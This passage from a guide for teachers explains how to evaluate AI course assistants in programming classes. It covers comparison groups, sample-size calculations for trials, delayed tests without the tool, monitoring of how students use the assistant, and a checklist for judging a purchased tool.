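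The meaning of the result depends on the comparison group. Comparing the assistant's users with students who practise without AI shows whether it helps or harms compared with working alone, but those students need supervision to keep them from using a chatbot. They also need to practise. Northcutt's team gave 2,383 people an hour of preparation for the GRE, an entrance exam for graduate schools, with an AI tutor, a human tutor or unrelated videos. AI tutoring raised scores by about 6 percentage points more than the videos and by about as much as human tutoring. But no group practised alone, so some of the gain may come from an hour of practice rather than from the tutor.

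A general-purpose assistant is usually the most informative comparison for a course assistant, because many students would otherwise use one. If students learn equally well with both, the guardrail may be slowing them down without helping them learn more. Comparing the course assistant with the usual teaching shows what adopting it would change, but students in both groups will bring their own chatbots, as they could in Maryland. The teacher should at least ask them what they used.

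Satisfaction ratings and assignment scores can't replace the test. Nearly every student in the Florida trial passed every exercise, so those scores could hardly have distinguished a good assistant from a bad one. In Bastani's trial, the practice scores were misleading. Satisfaction ratings do differ between assistants, but they reflect how pleasant students found them.

#### How many students the trial needs

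The number depends on the size of the effect. Researchers usually accept a 5% risk of finding a difference where none exists, and want an 80% chance of detecting a real one (80% power). For two equal groups, the number of students in each is roughly

n ≈ 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / d² ≈ 15.7 / d²

Here d is the effect size in standard deviations, 1.96 comes from the 5% significance level, and 0.84 comes from 80% power. Halving the effect size quadruples the number of students needed.

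Teachers often assign whole classes to a condition instead of individual students, partly because students in one room share tools and tips. But classmates also share a teacher and a timetable, so their scores resemble each other and each extra student adds less information. For classes of m students, the number of students needed is multiplied by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where ρ is the share of the variation in scores that lies between classes. With 30 students per class and a ρ of 0.05, the factor is 1 + 29 × 0.05 = 2.45.

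| Effect size | Where it appeared | Students per group | Students per group, whole classes | Classes of 30 per group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.74 | Shen and Tamkin's quiz | 29 | 71 | 3 |
| 0.37 | Maryland grades | 115 | 281 | 10 |
| 0.23 | Fischer and colleagues' AI tutor | 297 | 727 | 25 |
| 0.14 | Maier and colleagues' average | about 800 | about 1,960 | 66 |

With only three classes per group, the formula underestimates the number of classes needed, so a careful designer would use more. One class per group is too few, however large the classes are. At a ρ of 0.05, two classes taught identically differ by about a quarter of an SD on average, which is about as large as the effect Fischer and colleagues found.

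Effects of around 0.2 SD are realistic for a good design. In a field experiment by Gallegos, guidance on using a university's course assistant raised final exam scores by 0.21 SD. Many trials of programming assistants have about 30 students per group, which gives them 80% power only for effects of about 0.72 SD or more. If the true effect is 0.23 SD, such a trial will find a significant difference about one time in seven, and when it does, its estimate will be above 0.5 SD, more than twice the true effect.

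The Florida trial had groups of 37 and 30 students, and detecting a real gap as large as the one it found in comprehension (67% against 48%) takes about 100 per group. Sankaranarayanan's trial had 26 per group, which was plenty to show the harm from unrestricted AI. But it would have needed about 600 per group to distinguish the 69% for students who coded by hand from the 62% for those who explained generated code, so it can't show that explaining code is as good as writing it.

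A trial needs fewer students if they take a test beforehand. If scores on that test correlate at 0.7 with final scores, adjusting for them roughly halves the number of students needed. Dropouts and students who don't use the assistant increase that number. If only half of the students open the assistant and the others gain nothing, the average effect halves and the trial needs four times as many students. A teacher with 60 students can still check for serious harm and then combine results over several years.

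### Stage 3: a delayed test and a task without the tool

Northcutt's team tested people only immediately after the tutoring. The third stage repeats the test at least a week later, with new problems. In their trial with more than 6,000 pupils, Oreopoulos and colleagues also assigned each pupil one of two mathematics topics to practise and tested them a week later on practised and unpractised material. A programming course could adapt this by giving half the students the assistant for indices and the other half the assistant for dictionaries. Each student has the assistant for one topic, and the teacher can compare their results on the two.

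If students build programs with AI, the course should also ask them to change their own code without it. A week after a student repairs `bar`, the instructor could ask them to make it work on a grid of any size. The two 10s in the boundary test must become `len(values)` and `len(values[0])`, while both zeros stay. A student who copied that line may not know which numbers describe the grid.

*A Tool-Invariant Framework for Teaching and Assessing Computational Methods* argues that a course can now validly measure coding fluency only when students work without AI. It describes a physics course with weekly coding quizzes, taken in a browser that locks students out of other programs, and a plan for students to defend the projects they build with AI. The quizzes test whether students can write code, and the defences test whether they can direct an agent and answer for the result, so a course that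 teaches both skills needs both assessments. Data on the full design are not yet available and will come from the class that began in autumn 2026.

### Stage 4: monitor the course

A trial covers a few weeks with volunteers, so the last stage follows ordinary use. Four signals are cheap to collect:

- *Requests for full answers.* Teachers can track the share of messages that ask for a solution, for each exercise and week, along with the share of replies that give one. In *LLM Pedagogical Behavior in AI Tutoring Interactions* (2026), more than half of the 14,637 classified replies were complete solutions, and fewer than 5% were hints, prompts or minimal replies.
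- *Use of outside chatbots.* Logs don't record this, so the course needs a short anonymous survey, with the same question each time.
- *Use of the assistant.* Oreopoulos and Low (2026), in *One Click Away*, followed pupils with the AI tutor Khanmigo for two years. Nearly all tried it, but the median pupil sent it a message in only 17% of the exercise sessions in which they made a mistake.
- *Attendance and participation.* A fall after the assistant arrives is worth investigating, even though the large drop in Maryland is hard to interpret. Parallel groups without the assistant make a better comparison than last year's class.

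Teachers can also look at what students do after getting help. *The Missing Evaluation Axis* (2026) proposes judging a tutor this way and draws on almost 36,000 code submissions from an introductory course at the University of California, Berkeley. For `bar`, the teacher could check whether students who get a hint about negative indices change the lower limit in their next submission.

None of these signals proves that the assistant is at fault. Neagu and colleagues point out that a student who skips the guidance may have been stuck for hours and need an answer. If requests for solutions suddenly double on one exercise, it makes sense to check the exercise first.

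### A checklist for a tool someone else has built

Teachers can seldom run a trial before they buy a tool. Edtech Insiders reports in *New Tutoring Benchmarks Continue to Reveal Gaps in AI Models* that most educational technology companies don't test their products against the research benchmarks, so the teacher has to ask for evidence and do some of the testing.

| Question | What to look for |
|---|---|
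| Does the tool leave students the work they must learn to do? | Limits that the teacher can set for each exercise |
| What shows that students learn? | A randomised trial with an unassisted test, preferably a delayed one. Ratings, time saved and assignment scores are not enough |
| What did the trial compare it with? | A general-purpose assistant, or the same amount of practice without AI |
| Was the trial large enough? | About 300 students per group for an effect of 0.23, and more if it assigned whole classes |
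| Who ran it? | Outsiders, or a team that published its plan beforehand |
| How often does it leak solutions? | A rate for restricted requests only. Send it 50 of your students' own, including blunt ones |
| How often is it wrong or uselessly vague? | Score the same 50 replies with a colleague |
| Does it notice what the student has missed? | Give it `bar`, report only the crash and suggest `i < 10 and j < 10`. It should lead you to the top edge |
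| Does the help shrink as students improve? | A rule the supplier can explain, and exercises with no help at the end of each topic |
| What happens when the model changes? | Notice in advance, and time to rerun your 50 requests |
| Who reads students' messages? | A short notice that names the company, the staff with access and the date of deletion |
| Will students use it? | Figures for regular use, not for accounts created |
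| When would you stop using it? | A result that you write down before the term starts |
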